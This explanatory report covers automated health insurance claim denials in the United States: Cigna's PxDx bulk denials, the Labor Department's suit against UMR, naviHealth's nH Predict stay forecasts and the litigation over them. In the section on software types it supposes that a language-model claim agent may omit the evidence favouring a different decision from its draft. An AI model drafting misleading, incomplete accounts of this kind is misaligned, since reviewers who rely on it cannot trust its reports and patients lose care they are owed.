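# Automated Insurance Claim Denials and the Oversight of AI Claim Agents

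## How a claim is decided and where software enters

An automated claim denial is an insurer's refusal, based on software output, to pay a claim, such as one for a hospital stay, a damaged roof or an injury from a car crash. American insurers have long used software to process claims, and the current dispute is about how much a human reviewer adds before the denial goes out. In several class actions, patients allege that health insurers relied on algorithms without assessing the individual case. Those suits were still moving through the courts in May 2026, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF. Many insurers pledged in 2025 that medical professionals would review any denial of prior authorization (approval before treatment) that involves a clinical question.

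Most of the litigation and new laws concern health insurance, which also has the most detailed rules on who must review a case.

### From the doctor's order to the external review

Suppose a surgeon orders two weeks of inpatient rehabilitation for a patient who has a new hip and coverage through an employer. The plan requires prior authorization for such stays, which means the insurer decides whether to cover the care before it begins. The surgeon's office sends a request with diagnosis codes, procedure codes and pages from the medical record. At the insurer, staff or software match the request to the member's file and check that the policy includes the service.

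The next step is utilization review, which checks whether the care is medically necessary under the standard that the plan or the law sets. Usually a nurse compares the record with written clinical criteria and can approve the stay. If the record doesn't seem to meet them, the file goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer and decides or signs coverage decisions. A decision to deny, reduce or end coverage is called an adverse determination. The federal rule for employer plans, eCFR's *§ 2560.503-1 Claims procedure*, gives the plan 15 days to decide this kind of request, with one possible extension of 15 more, and at most 72 hours if the case is urgent.

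An insurer may review care again after approving it. In concurrent review, which takes place while the care is under way, a reviewer might conclude on the eighth of fourteen approved days that the patient could go home. The federal rule treats a cut before the end of the approved period as an adverse determination, and the plan must give notice early enough for the patient to appeal and get an answer before the coverage stops. An insurer can also review care after the patient has received it, when it gets a claim, which is a request to pay for that care. The plan has 30 days to refuse the claim. A denial at this stage leaves an unpaid bill, whereas a denial in advance may mean that the patient goes without the care.

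If the plan denies the claim, it must send a notice. *Internal Claims and Appeals and the External Review Process Overview* (2025), a training document from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, lists the contents: the specific reasons, the denial code and its meaning, the standard the plan applied, and the patient's appeal rights. For a medical necessity denial, the plan can explain its clinical judgment in the letter or offer to send the explanation free on request. A patient who receives only the offer and never asks will not learn whether anyone had written an explanation. The employer-plan rule also does not require the letter to disclose that software took part.

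The patient has 180 days to file an internal appeal, which the plan itself decides. For employer plans, the federal rule sets much stricter requirements for who decides the appeal than for who makes the first decision. The person deciding the appeal cannot be the one who issued the denial or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the denial. If the denial rests on medical judgment, they must also consult a health professional who is trained in the relevant field and had no part in the original decision. The rule doesn't require this consultation for the first decision, so patients are guaranteed it only if they appeal.

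A patient who loses the internal appeal may be able to ask for external review by an independent review organization with no stake in the plan. CMS's minimum standards for state-run external review give the patient at least four months to apply and the reviewer 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in an expedited case. The decision binds the plan. Medicare patients with private coverage have more levels of appeal under the federal regulations reproduced on GovInfo. The plan reconsiders first, and the case can then go to an independent review entity, an administrative law judge, the Medicare Appeals Council and finally a court.

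### Medical necessity denials and administrative denials

A medical necessity denial is a judgment about the patient. For example, the plan may cover inpatient rehabilitation, but the reviewer thinks this patient could manage with therapy at home. An administrative denial is based on the paperwork or the contract. The hospital may have used the wrong code or filed late, or the policy may exclude the service for everyone.

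Many protections apply only to denials based on medical necessity. Federal external review excludes disputes that involve only how to interpret a contract or law. KFF found that almost all state laws on AI in utilization review also focus on medical necessity and do not necessarily cover denials made because the plan excludes a service. Since the insurer assigns the reason for the denial, it also initially determines which protections the patient gets.

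KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) analyzes reports from insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own coverage. Medical necessity made up only 5% of the reasons these insurers gave for denying in-network claims. Administrative problems made up 25%, excluded services 13%, missing authorizations or referrals 9%, and a catch-all "other" 36%. The data count reasons, so one claim can appear several times, and they omit prior authorization requests, where medical necessity is probably a much more common reason for denial. For bills that arrive after care, a law requiring a doctor to review every medical necessity denial would not apply to most of the reported reasons.

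Deciding whether a code correctly describes a treatment may take medical judgment, so CMS allows external review of some coding disputes under the federal law against surprise bills.

### Types of coverage and their regulators

Medicare, the federal program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, has two forms. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals through CMS and requires prior authorization for only a short list of services, including certain outpatient procedures and non-emergency ambulance trips. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage, and 99% of members need prior authorization for some services, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). *Medicare Advantage in 2026* (Freed, Biniek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Medicare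 Advantage has covered more than half of eligible beneficiaries since 2023, and KFF puts the current share at 55%. CMS also regulates these insurers. Its rule, as published by FindLaw, requires a physician or other appropriate health professional to review a medical necessity denial before the insurer issues it.

Medicaid covers people with low incomes. States run it under federal rules, mostly through managed care companies. Those rules require that "an individual" with suitable expertise make any decision to deny a service, but they do not mention AI. States can add terms to their contracts with the companies, such as a duty to disclose the use of AI.

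Who regulates a private plan depends on who pays its claims. When a person or an employer buys a policy from an insurer, the state insurance department regulates it, and federal law sets minimum standards for appeals. In a self-insured plan, the employer pays the claims from its own money and often hires an outside company to process them. The US Department of Labor oversees these plans under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which mostly exempts them from state insurance law. KFF's *Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2025) found that 67% of covered workers were in self-insured plans, and 80% at firms with 200 or more workers. Two people with the same insurer's name on their cards may therefore have quite different rights against an automated denial.

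### Three kinds of software

The disputed systems fall into three broad kinds, and they leave the human reviewer with very different things to look at.

The oldest kind of claim software applies fixed rules. For example, someone decides in advance that the insurer will pay for a given test when the patient has one of a dozen listed diagnoses, and the software compares the codes on each claim with the list. The same claim always gets the same result, and anyone who can see the list can check it. If the codes don't match, the reviewer sees only the mismatch and has to open the medical record to find out whether the doctor had a good reason for the test.

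Statistical models, which developers fit to the records of past patients, forecast something about a new patient, such as how many days of nursing-home care a person of that age and with that diagnosis will need. A model's forecasts can be accurate on average over thousands of patients and still be badly wrong for one whose wound became infected in the second week. The reviewer gets a number with no chain of reasoning to check for mistakes, so to test it they have to work out a separate estimate from the patient's record.

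Large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to process and write prose, can read the claim file, including doctors' notes, scanned faxes and policy wording, and write a decision with reasons. A system that uses such a model to carry out several steps of a claim is called a claim agent. The reviewer gets a written argument, perhaps with quotations from the chart and a citation to the policy. In one respect this is easier to check than a number, because each cited fact should appear in the file. But the draft may leave out the one nursing note that supports a different decision, and a reviewer who reads only the draft won't see the omission, even after confirming that the reasoning is consistent.

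### How widely insurers use AI

The broadest count of health insurers using AI comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators. Sixteen states sent large health insurers a questionnaire in October 2024, with answers due in January 2025. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues reports that 78 of the 93 companies, or 84%, used AI or machine learning.

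That figure covers ten areas of work, including pricing, fraud detection and sales, so it does not measure automated denials. For prior authorization, 52 (68%) of the 76 companies that sell individual policies were using, planning to use or exploring AI to approve requests, and 9 (12%) to deny them. Of the 76, 29 had systems in operation for approvals and 4 for denials. One company wrote that its model either approved a request or sent it on for normal human review, and was "NOT to deny authorizations". Such a design still shapes denials to some degree, because the human reviewers see only the requests that the software did not approve, and they may know that it did not approve them.

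The questionnaire's definition of AI left out algorithms that follow predetermined steps and expressly excluded scorecards that map characteristics to decisions in a fixed way. An insurer that denied claims by matching codes could therefore have truthfully answered that it used no AI to do so. The questions also covered only individual, employer-group and student policies, not Medicare Advantage or the processing of claims for self-insured employers.

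The states also asked what share of the companies' algorithms ran with no human intervention. Of 84 answers, 54 were zero and another 27 were 5% or less, while two companies put the share at 75%. The companies reported that the software far more often suggested an answer or supplied information to a person who decided. The companies were describing how they designed their own systems, and their answers do not show how long the person spends on a case or how often that person departs from the suggestion. One company described tools that monitor the timing of decisions to detect automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Many more insurers, nearly 92% according to the NAIC, had general governance principles modeled on the regulators' own.

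### Why insurers automate, and why wrong denials survive

Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million prior authorization requests in 2024, and insurers on HealthCare.gov received about 496 million claims. More than 90% of the Medicare Advantage requests were fully approved. If software can clear the easy requests immediately, patients wait less and clinicians have more time for the hard ones. Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025) reports that the two main associations of health insurers made a similar case to state regulators in 2025 and urged a common data format for all plans. The National Health Law Program (2024), an advocacy group, also notes the hope for less paperwork and faster decisions, but it lists risks including bias, misaligned incentives and the use of tools for purposes their designers never intended.

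Review can also save money by stopping wasteful care. Prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips saved traditional Medicare about $650 million over four years. This supports reviewing requests, but it does not show that software should do the reviewing. Insurers report savings from AI too, but the figures are hard to interpret. Sun Life, which serves self-insured employers, said that AI and digital health tools, together with other cost controls, saved the company and its clients more than $68 million in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026). AI's share of those savings is unclear. Hospitals and doctors have AI that can write up visits and pick billing codes that pay more, which gives insurers another reason to automate the checking.

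Appeals are supposed to catch errors, but few patients file them. On HealthCare.gov, patients appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims in 2024, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. In Medicare Advantage, 11.5% of denied prior authorization requests led to an appeal, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those denials. People presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, and KFF notes that the original request may have lacked a document, so the reversal rate doesn't show that four in five denials were wrong. About 3.6 million denials went unappealed that year, and the published data don't show how many of them insurers would have reversed.

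Many patients do not know their appeal rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. AI tools that draft appeal letters may lead more patients to appeal, but for now an insurer that wrongly denies a claim usually faces no appeal. Some claims software learns from past decisions. In those records, a wrong denial that nobody appealed looks the same as a correct one, so a model trained on them can learn to repeat the error.

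## Cigna's PxDx and UMR: denying claims in bulk

In March 2023, the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and the news service The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna were denying claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It applies fixed rules, like the oldest claim software. Patients in California sued Cigna over PxDx that July. A week later, the US Department of Labor sued UMR, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processes claims for self-insured employers, alleging that it had denied claims based on a diagnosis code alone or without applying any standard.

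### How PxDx turns a mismatch into a denial

PxDx uses a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for each one. After the patient has received the care, the doctor's office sends a claim with procedure and diagnosis codes, and the software checks whether the two match on the list. If they do, Cigna pays automatically. If they don't, the software marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary and sends it to a medical director in a batch with other mismatches. The director signs the batch electronically, according to former Cigna employees, and each patient gets a letter with the director's name on it.

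Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, got one of these letters. He had persistent bone pain, and in the fall of 2021 his doctor ordered a blood test for vitamin D, which confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he was deficient. Seven months after the blood draw, an outside reviewer decided the test was justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

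The system dates from the early 2010s. Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who had spent years advising insurers and private equity firms on savings, joined Cigna in 2010 and developed it with his team. Until then, a nurse and a medical director reviewed denials on medical grounds. Former executives said a review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna saved money by paying for cheap tests. Muney said his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealthcare told ProPublica that its technology makes fast decisions in compliance with the law, but did not directly address whether it uses anything like PxDx.

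In a 2014 internal presentation, Cigna officials weighed adding to the list a test of the autonomic nervous system, which can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. Cigna was then paying every claim for the test without review. The officials estimated that listing it would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If an ordinary medical review cost a few hundred dollars, reviewing these claims one by one would have cost more than it saved, so bulk signing made it worthwhile to issue denials that Cigna would otherwise not have issued. Cigna added the test, although the officials acknowledged that patients would have "a negative customer experience" and might pay more themselves.

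### ProPublica's figures and Cigna's reply

Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records the reporters reviewed. One medical director denied about 121,000 claims in January and February, and two others denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard of how quickly they cleared these cases. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took about 10 seconds. Muney said neither a doctor nor a nurse reviews PxDx claims.

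Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors denied claims without examining them. It describes PxDx as a simple sorting tool, not AI, that speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests. Cigna also says the review never prevents a patient from being treated, because it happens after the care. That is true of the care under review, and it distinguishes PxDx from prior authorization, but a patient who gets an unexpected bill for one test may hesitate to have another.

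It is harder to accept that PxDx speeds up payment for every item on the list. Cigna had already been paying for the nerve test without review, so adding the test to the list can hardly have sped up approvals. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, similarly objected that Cigna used to pay all these claims and then stopped.

In its answer to the California suit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Checking codes against a list is an algorithm in the usual technical sense, though a very simple one. Nothing in the descriptions of PxDx suggests that it learns from data, so a law that applies only to AI might not cover it.

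Cigna described its review process more fully in a court filing by both sides, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It said that medical directors could approve a denial after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim", but did not mention the patient's medical record. Cigna also called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate, without offering another, and argued that its directors could work quickly because the coverage policies already reflected the scientific evidence.

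That argument has some merit, since doctors can exercise medical judgment when they write a list as well as when they read a chart. A well-made list also treats patients with the same codes alike. But the plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide claims, and a judgment made in advance about a type of test cannot account for facts about a patient that the codes leave out.

### What the review times show

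At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Ten minutes is a modest estimate of the time needed to open a file, read the doctor's notes and compare them with the policy. The table assumes that a full-time doctor works about 350 hours in two months.

| Time per denial | Total for 300,000 denials | Full-time doctors needed for two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 14 |
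| 10 minutes | 50,000 hours | 143 |

At that average, the director who signed 121,000 denials would have spent about 40 hours on them over the two months. At ten minutes each, they would have taken almost ten years of work.

If the records are even roughly right, nearly all of these patients got no individual review of their medical history before the denial. The review time is an average, so a director may sometimes have looked at a claim properly, but this can't have happened often. If the doctors had spent all 100 hours on ten-minute reviews, they would have completed 600, or 0.2% of the total, with no time left to sign the rest. Even if the true average were 50 times the disputed figure, a doctor would have had one minute per claim, which is enough to compare a code with a policy but hardly enough to read a medical record.

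The arithmetic does not show that the denials were wrong. Muney said that PxDx let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny, and he may be right about many of them. A doctor who spent ten minutes on a claim might have reached the same decision. Errors are most likely where the codes describe the patient badly, because the doctor's office left out a diagnosis or the patient had an unusual reason for the test. To find out how often the denials were wrong, independent doctors would need to review a random sample of them with the full medical records. ProPublica's figures also cover only denials, so they can't be used to calculate the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that the medical directors changed.

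Appeals are a poor substitute for such a sample because few denials are appealed. Cigna estimated in one document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unchallenged. Critics of automated denials, including patients who have sued insurers, often allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That figure matches federal data for 2021, reported by PBS News Hour, in which customers appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million denials. The federal figure is a share of denials rather than of policyholders, and it covers many insurers and every kind of denial, so it does not measure appeals against PxDx. Cigna's own estimate is 25 times as high and is the better guide to what the company expected.

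### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

The California case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began on July 24, 2023. By the following June it had six named plaintiffs, who wanted to represent a larger class of patients. Their complaint, Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), draws on ProPublica's reporting. It makes three legal claims:

- Cigna wrongly denied benefits that the plans owed.
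- Cigna breached its duty under the federal benefits law ERISA to follow the terms of the plans, which allegedly promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity.
- Cigna violated California's Unfair Competition Law by breaking a state rule that only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary.

Cigna asked the court to dismiss the whole case. On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California granted the motion in part (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The claim for unpaid benefits failed for all six plaintiffs because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Suzanne Kisting-Leung had quoted a Cigna coverage policy under which an ultrasound like hers could be medically necessary, but that policy is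 a guideline Cigna uses for deciding claims and isn't part of the plan.

The claim for breach of duty survived for three plaintiffs: Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise in the plans because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Drozd rejected this reading, even assuming that Cigna had discretion to interpret the plans, and found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicts with their plain language. The state claim also survived for Dababneh and Abbas. Taking the complaint as true, Drozd wrote, the algorithm was making the denials, and doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee it.

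Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the state claim. Drozd agreed that it normally would when patients complain about how their claims were processed, but he applied an exception for state laws that regulate insurance. He reasoned that the California rule qualifies because it limits what insurers and customers can agree on. Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy that lets someone or something other than a licensed health professional decide medical necessity.

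The ruling does not establish what Cigna did. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss considers only whether the plaintiffs have stated a plausible legal claim, as Courthouse News explained in its report. Cigna later wrote in the joint scheduling report that the court had found nothing in the plans that prohibits a system like PxDx. This favorable account is hard to reconcile with Drozd's finding that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a violation of the plan terms.

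### The plaintiffs whose claims PxDx had not handled

Kisting-Leung, Christina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow lost the two legal claims that depended on PxDx. Cigna submitted a sworn statement from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, that whenever it denies a claim through PxDx, the patient and the provider each get a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy. Kessel said there were no such letters for these three women. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna often fails to disclose its use of PxDx but offered no evidence for this, and Drozd found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. They therefore couldn't sue over PxDx, even though Cigna had denied those claims.

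On this evidence, PxDx never processed the claim of the patient the case is named after. Her mistake is understandable, because the denial letter need not mention software. A patient may have to infer its use from the wording, while the insurer has the records that settle the question. Kessel's account suggests that PxDx leaves distinctive records. If an insurer's software left no such records, both sides might find it harder to prove whether a patient had sued over the right system.

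Drozd dismissed Rentsch's state claim as too late because the plaintiffs had alleged that a 2016 letter to Rentsch mentioned PxDx. The ERISA claim survived because its time limit depends on when Rentsch actually knew of the alleged violation, and the plaintiffs alleged that this was in March 2023, when Rentsch read ProPublica's article. In its answer, Cigna then denied having sent the 2016 letter.

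### The case after August 2026

The plaintiffs had permission to amend their complaint but chose not to. On August 12, 2026, the parties filed the *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), which removed Abbas and expressly left the other two plaintiffs' claims in place. Georgetown Law's docket for the case lists an "order of dismissal" the next day, but Dababneh and Rentsch remained in the case. Because Rentsch had already lost the state claim, Dababneh is now the only named plaintiff pursuing it.

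By August 24, 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had begun questioning its witnesses under oath, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). They were coordinating this with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar suit over PxDx in Connecticut. The parties asked the court to set deadlines of October 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a class, January 2027 for Cigna's response, and March 2027 for the plaintiffs' reply. An earlier order had scheduled the trial for November 30, 2027.

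The request for class status matters because each bill is only a few hundred dollars, and hardly anyone would sue over that alone. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna applied a single process to everyone. Cigna replies that each test has its own coverage policy, that only some patients appealed, and that many who saw in-network doctors should not have had to pay the denied bill under those doctors' contracts. These differences affect who lost money and how much, but they seem less relevant to the issue in the surviving claims, which is whether a medical director made the decision.

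### The Labor Department's suit against UMR

UMR is the largest US company that processes medical claims for other organizations' health plans. Because the employers it serves are self-insured, enforcement falls largely to the federal government. On July 31, 2023, the Department of Labor sued UMR for routinely denying claims for emergency care and urine drug tests at at least 2,136 of these plans. The denials went back to 2015, according to the hospital association AHA (2023).

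The plans used a "prudent layperson" standard for emergency care, which asks whether someone with ordinary medical knowledge would reasonably have thought the situation was an emergency. The Spokesman-Review's *US Labor Department sues UnitedHealth Group over denied claims* reports that the department alleged UMR instead denied claims solely because of their diagnosis codes. If a patient goes to the hospital with chest pain and the doctors find only heartburn, the final code will be for heartburn, even though the patient had good reason to fear a heart attack. A rule based only on this code cannot apply the standard, because the code doesn't record what the patient felt on arrival.

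The department alleged that, for the drug tests, UMR "applied no standard and simply denied all the claims". The complaint also included evidence about errors, which the public figures on PxDx lack. UMR found that patients had won 98% of appeals over drug tests from emergency rooms, according to BenefitsPRO (2023). In 2018 it allegedly exempted emergency and urgent care but continued to deny every other drug test. The error rate among all denials may have been lower than the rate among appeals, but such a high reversal rate for one type of claim is good evidence that the rule was wrong, and UMR could find that rate by sorting its appeals by type. A UnitedHealthcare spokesperson responded that the suit concerned "administrative processes that are no longer in place" and that the company would defend itself vigorously.

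The two sides settled through mediation and submitted the agreement on February 7, 2025. The US Department of Labor called the terms fair in its *Acting Secretary of Labor's Memorandum of Law* (2025) and noted that UMR supported the settlement but did not agree with everything the department had written. The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin entered the settlement on March 19. Its *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) requires UMR to pay, or have others pay, at least $20.25 million. Patients get $68.85 for each covered drug test and can claim up to $103.27 more if they prove they paid it. UMR must reprocess emergency claims for its current clients' plans and pay the hospitals and doctors under the plan terms. Patients in former clients' plans can recover up to $353.22 per emergency claim with proof of payment.

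Under the order, UMR will charge these payments to its plan clients, the employers whose plans would have paid the claims in the first place. UMR must cover the administrative costs and make sure that the total reaches the minimum. It also owes a penalty, which the department set at 20% of the payments for drug tests and agreed to reduce to 10%. UMR's direct cost may therefore be far below the headline figure.

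UMR admitted no wrongdoing. It said it no longer uses either policy and agreed not to resume them unless the law changes to permit it, with 60 days' notice to the department. These commitments do not require UMR to have a person examine a claim before denying it under another rule.

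## nH Predict: when a forecast of nursing-home days becomes a target

nH Predict is a statistical model that forecasts how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, after leaving the hospital. Its maker, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group and manages this care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans and for other insurers. Cigna's PxDx handled bills for tests that patients had already had. A dispute over nH Predict usually concerns a patient who is still in bed and wants to stay longer.

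In 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth's managers pressed staff to end payment on the date the model had forecast. A Senate inquiry and class actions against UnitedHealth and Humana followed their series, which is reproduced on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. UnitedHealth says the model is a guide for planning care and that doctors make every denial.

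### What the model takes in and puts out

A naviHealth employee enters the patient's diagnosis, other medical problems, age and living situation, then answers set questions about what the patient can do, such as how much trouble they have eating with a spoon and whether they can read a newspaper. The model finds similar patients in a database of 6 million and produces a six-page report estimating the length of stay, the hours of therapy, the likely improvement, the help the patient will need at home and the risk of a return to the hospital. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

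The database records how long earlier patients stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that some people leave a nursing home because they can't pay or have poor insurance. If insurers cut those stays short, the model will forecast short stays for similar patients. naviHealth said its database includes other Medicare Advantage members, but it did not fully describe the sources and has published no study of the model's accuracy.

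Several former employees nevertheless found the model useful for understanding a patient's condition and likely needs. One supported it because most patients want to go home, where they are also less likely to get an infection. Nursing homes had reasons to keep people too long, and for decades some billed Medicare for care that patients didn't need. These former employees objected to how naviHealth applied the forecast after UnitedHealth's Optum division bought the company in May 2020.

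### How the forecast can set the date on which coverage ends

Two naviHealth managers, Allysia Druga and the physician Andrea Vogler, described the process in sworn statements filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays. Another 460 reviewers handle requests for admission. Both groups can approve care but can't deny it. If they can't establish that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who decides.

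Suppose the model forecasts a 17-day stay. The coordinator uses the forecast to help choose a review date and collects the patient's records from the nursing home by that date. The coordinator then approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. If the director finds that the patient no longer meets Medicare's criteria, the patient gets a notice that coverage is ending.

The forecast therefore influences when a patient's stay is reviewed, which can affect when coverage ends even if the director never sees the forecast. A review on day 16 can end coverage on day 17, while a review on day 24 with the same conclusion would give the patient another week. Druga said that coordinators are ultimately responsible for the schedule and use their clinical judgment. STAT reported that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date projected.

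UnitedHealth's lawyers wrote that medical directors decide "without relying on nH Predict", but the paragraph they cite from Druga's statement is narrower. In it, Druga said that naviHealth doesn't use the model to deny care and that only directors make denials, applying Medicare's criteria, but didn't say that directors disregard the forecast. Druga also said that from 2019 until May 2023, reviewers ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for nursing-home admission to a director. It is unclear why the process included that step if directors had no use for the report.

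In at least one case, a naviHealth medical director cited the forecast in asserting that a patient no longer met the criteria. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder, entered a nursing home in June 2019, and the model projected a stay of 16.6 days. The director mentioned that figure two days before the denial. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself or use the bathroom alone. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks of care. The case shows that a forecast can become part of a doctor's reasoning even though the doctor makes the formal decision, but it doesn't show how UnitedHealthcare's cases were decided, because it involved another insurer and predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth.

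### The 1% target

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that in 2022 naviHealth set coordinators a goal of keeping nursing-home stays within 3% of the days the model projected. For 2023 it narrowed the goal to less than 1%. The company measured this across a coordinator's patients, so if the model projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, the 2023 goal allowed them no more than 101 days in total.

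Former employees said that anyone who missed the goal risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing paperwork deadlines and performance goals, including this one. Other documents told staff that if a nursing home argued that a patient couldn't safely leave, they should say the projection already accounted for the severity of the illness and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

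UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth uses the model to deny care or rewards employees for doing so. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data, that it was one of several performance measures, and that supervisors looked for the reasons when it was missed. The spokesperson also said that the company did not apply the target to individual patients and that the talking points were meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. But the target appeared in a document setting out one case manager's own goals, and a staff presentation tracked it monthly. The target did not fully control the outcome, since the monthly figures show that case managers met it early in 2023 but exceeded it by the summer.

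### How a target can remove discretion without forbidding an override

If the forecast is right on average, a coordinator can in principle give each patient the right number of days and still meet a target for the average, because patients who recover quickly will balance those who recover slowly. But a margin of 1% leaves almost no room for chance.

Suppose the average forecast is 17 days, and the days patients really need vary around their forecasts with a standard deviation of 8 days (an assumption for illustration). For a coordinator with 100 patients, the average stay will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.8 days, or almost 5%. A coordinator who decided every case correctly would still exceed the 1% limit about 42% of the time, compared with about 26% under the old 3% limit. The 1% limit is therefore a poor measure of one employee, though it might be a sensible check on a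 whole company's forecasts, because the chance variation almost disappears over 100,000 patients.

A single difficult case can also use up the whole allowance. LeadingAge, an association that represents nursing homes, told the Senate about a patient whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran about 16 days past the 13.2 days the model projected. Covering those 16 days within a 1% limit takes 1,600 forecast days, or about 94 other patients with 17-day forecasts who all leave exactly on time, while a 3% limit takes about 31 such patients.

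Patients who leave early give the coordinator some room to let others stay past their forecasts. The 2023 document counted "short stays", which include patients who choose to recover at home or soon return to the hospital. A patient who gets worse and goes back to the hospital on day 5 of a 17-day forecast would therefore improve the coordinator's figures by 12 days.

No rule stops the coordinator from approving more days. But each approval counts against the coordinator, while a referral to a medical director doesn't, and only the director can deny. The director may assume that the coordinator has examined the patient's situation closely, and each can then point to the other as the person who exercised judgment. The workload adds to the pressure. One case manager, who had 27 patients and as many as 40 in a busy week, said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

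Some coordinators resisted. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that medical reviewers had overruled their recommendations for longer stays, including two for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior clinical manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trained its doctors to read every document in a case. If the complaints were accurate, reviewers who hadn't read the notes could overrule coordinators who knew the patients.

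Appeals might have discouraged early cutoffs, because an appeal keeps the patient in the nursing home for several more days. naviHealth counted appeals for each coordinator, but according to Lynch, her supervisor treated a high count as a failure to prepare patients for discharge and did not ask whether the forecasts had been wrong.

### What the Senate figures prove

In October 2024, the Democratic staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, chaired by Richard Blumenthal, published denial rates that insurers do not normally disclose. *Refusal of Recovery* covers UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS (which owns Aetna), the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The rates are for prior authorization of post-acute care, which is care in a facility after a hospital stay. These facilities include skilled nursing facilities, inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which offer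 more intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat the most seriously ill patients.

The table shows the share of requests each insurer initially denied in 2019 and 2022. The combined rates for Humana and CVS are calculated from the subcommittee's figures for each type of facility.

| Insurer | Skilled nursing | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care | All three combined |
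|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% → 12.6% | 43.6% → 71.4% | 53.7% → 83.7% | 8.7% → 22.7% |
| Humana | 7.1% → 6.3% | 55.4% → 51.3% | 57.3% → 61.4% | 20.7% → 24.6% |
| CVS | 18.8% → 19.7% | 39.3% → 48.1% | 61.7% → 72.5% | 24.1% → 25.9% |

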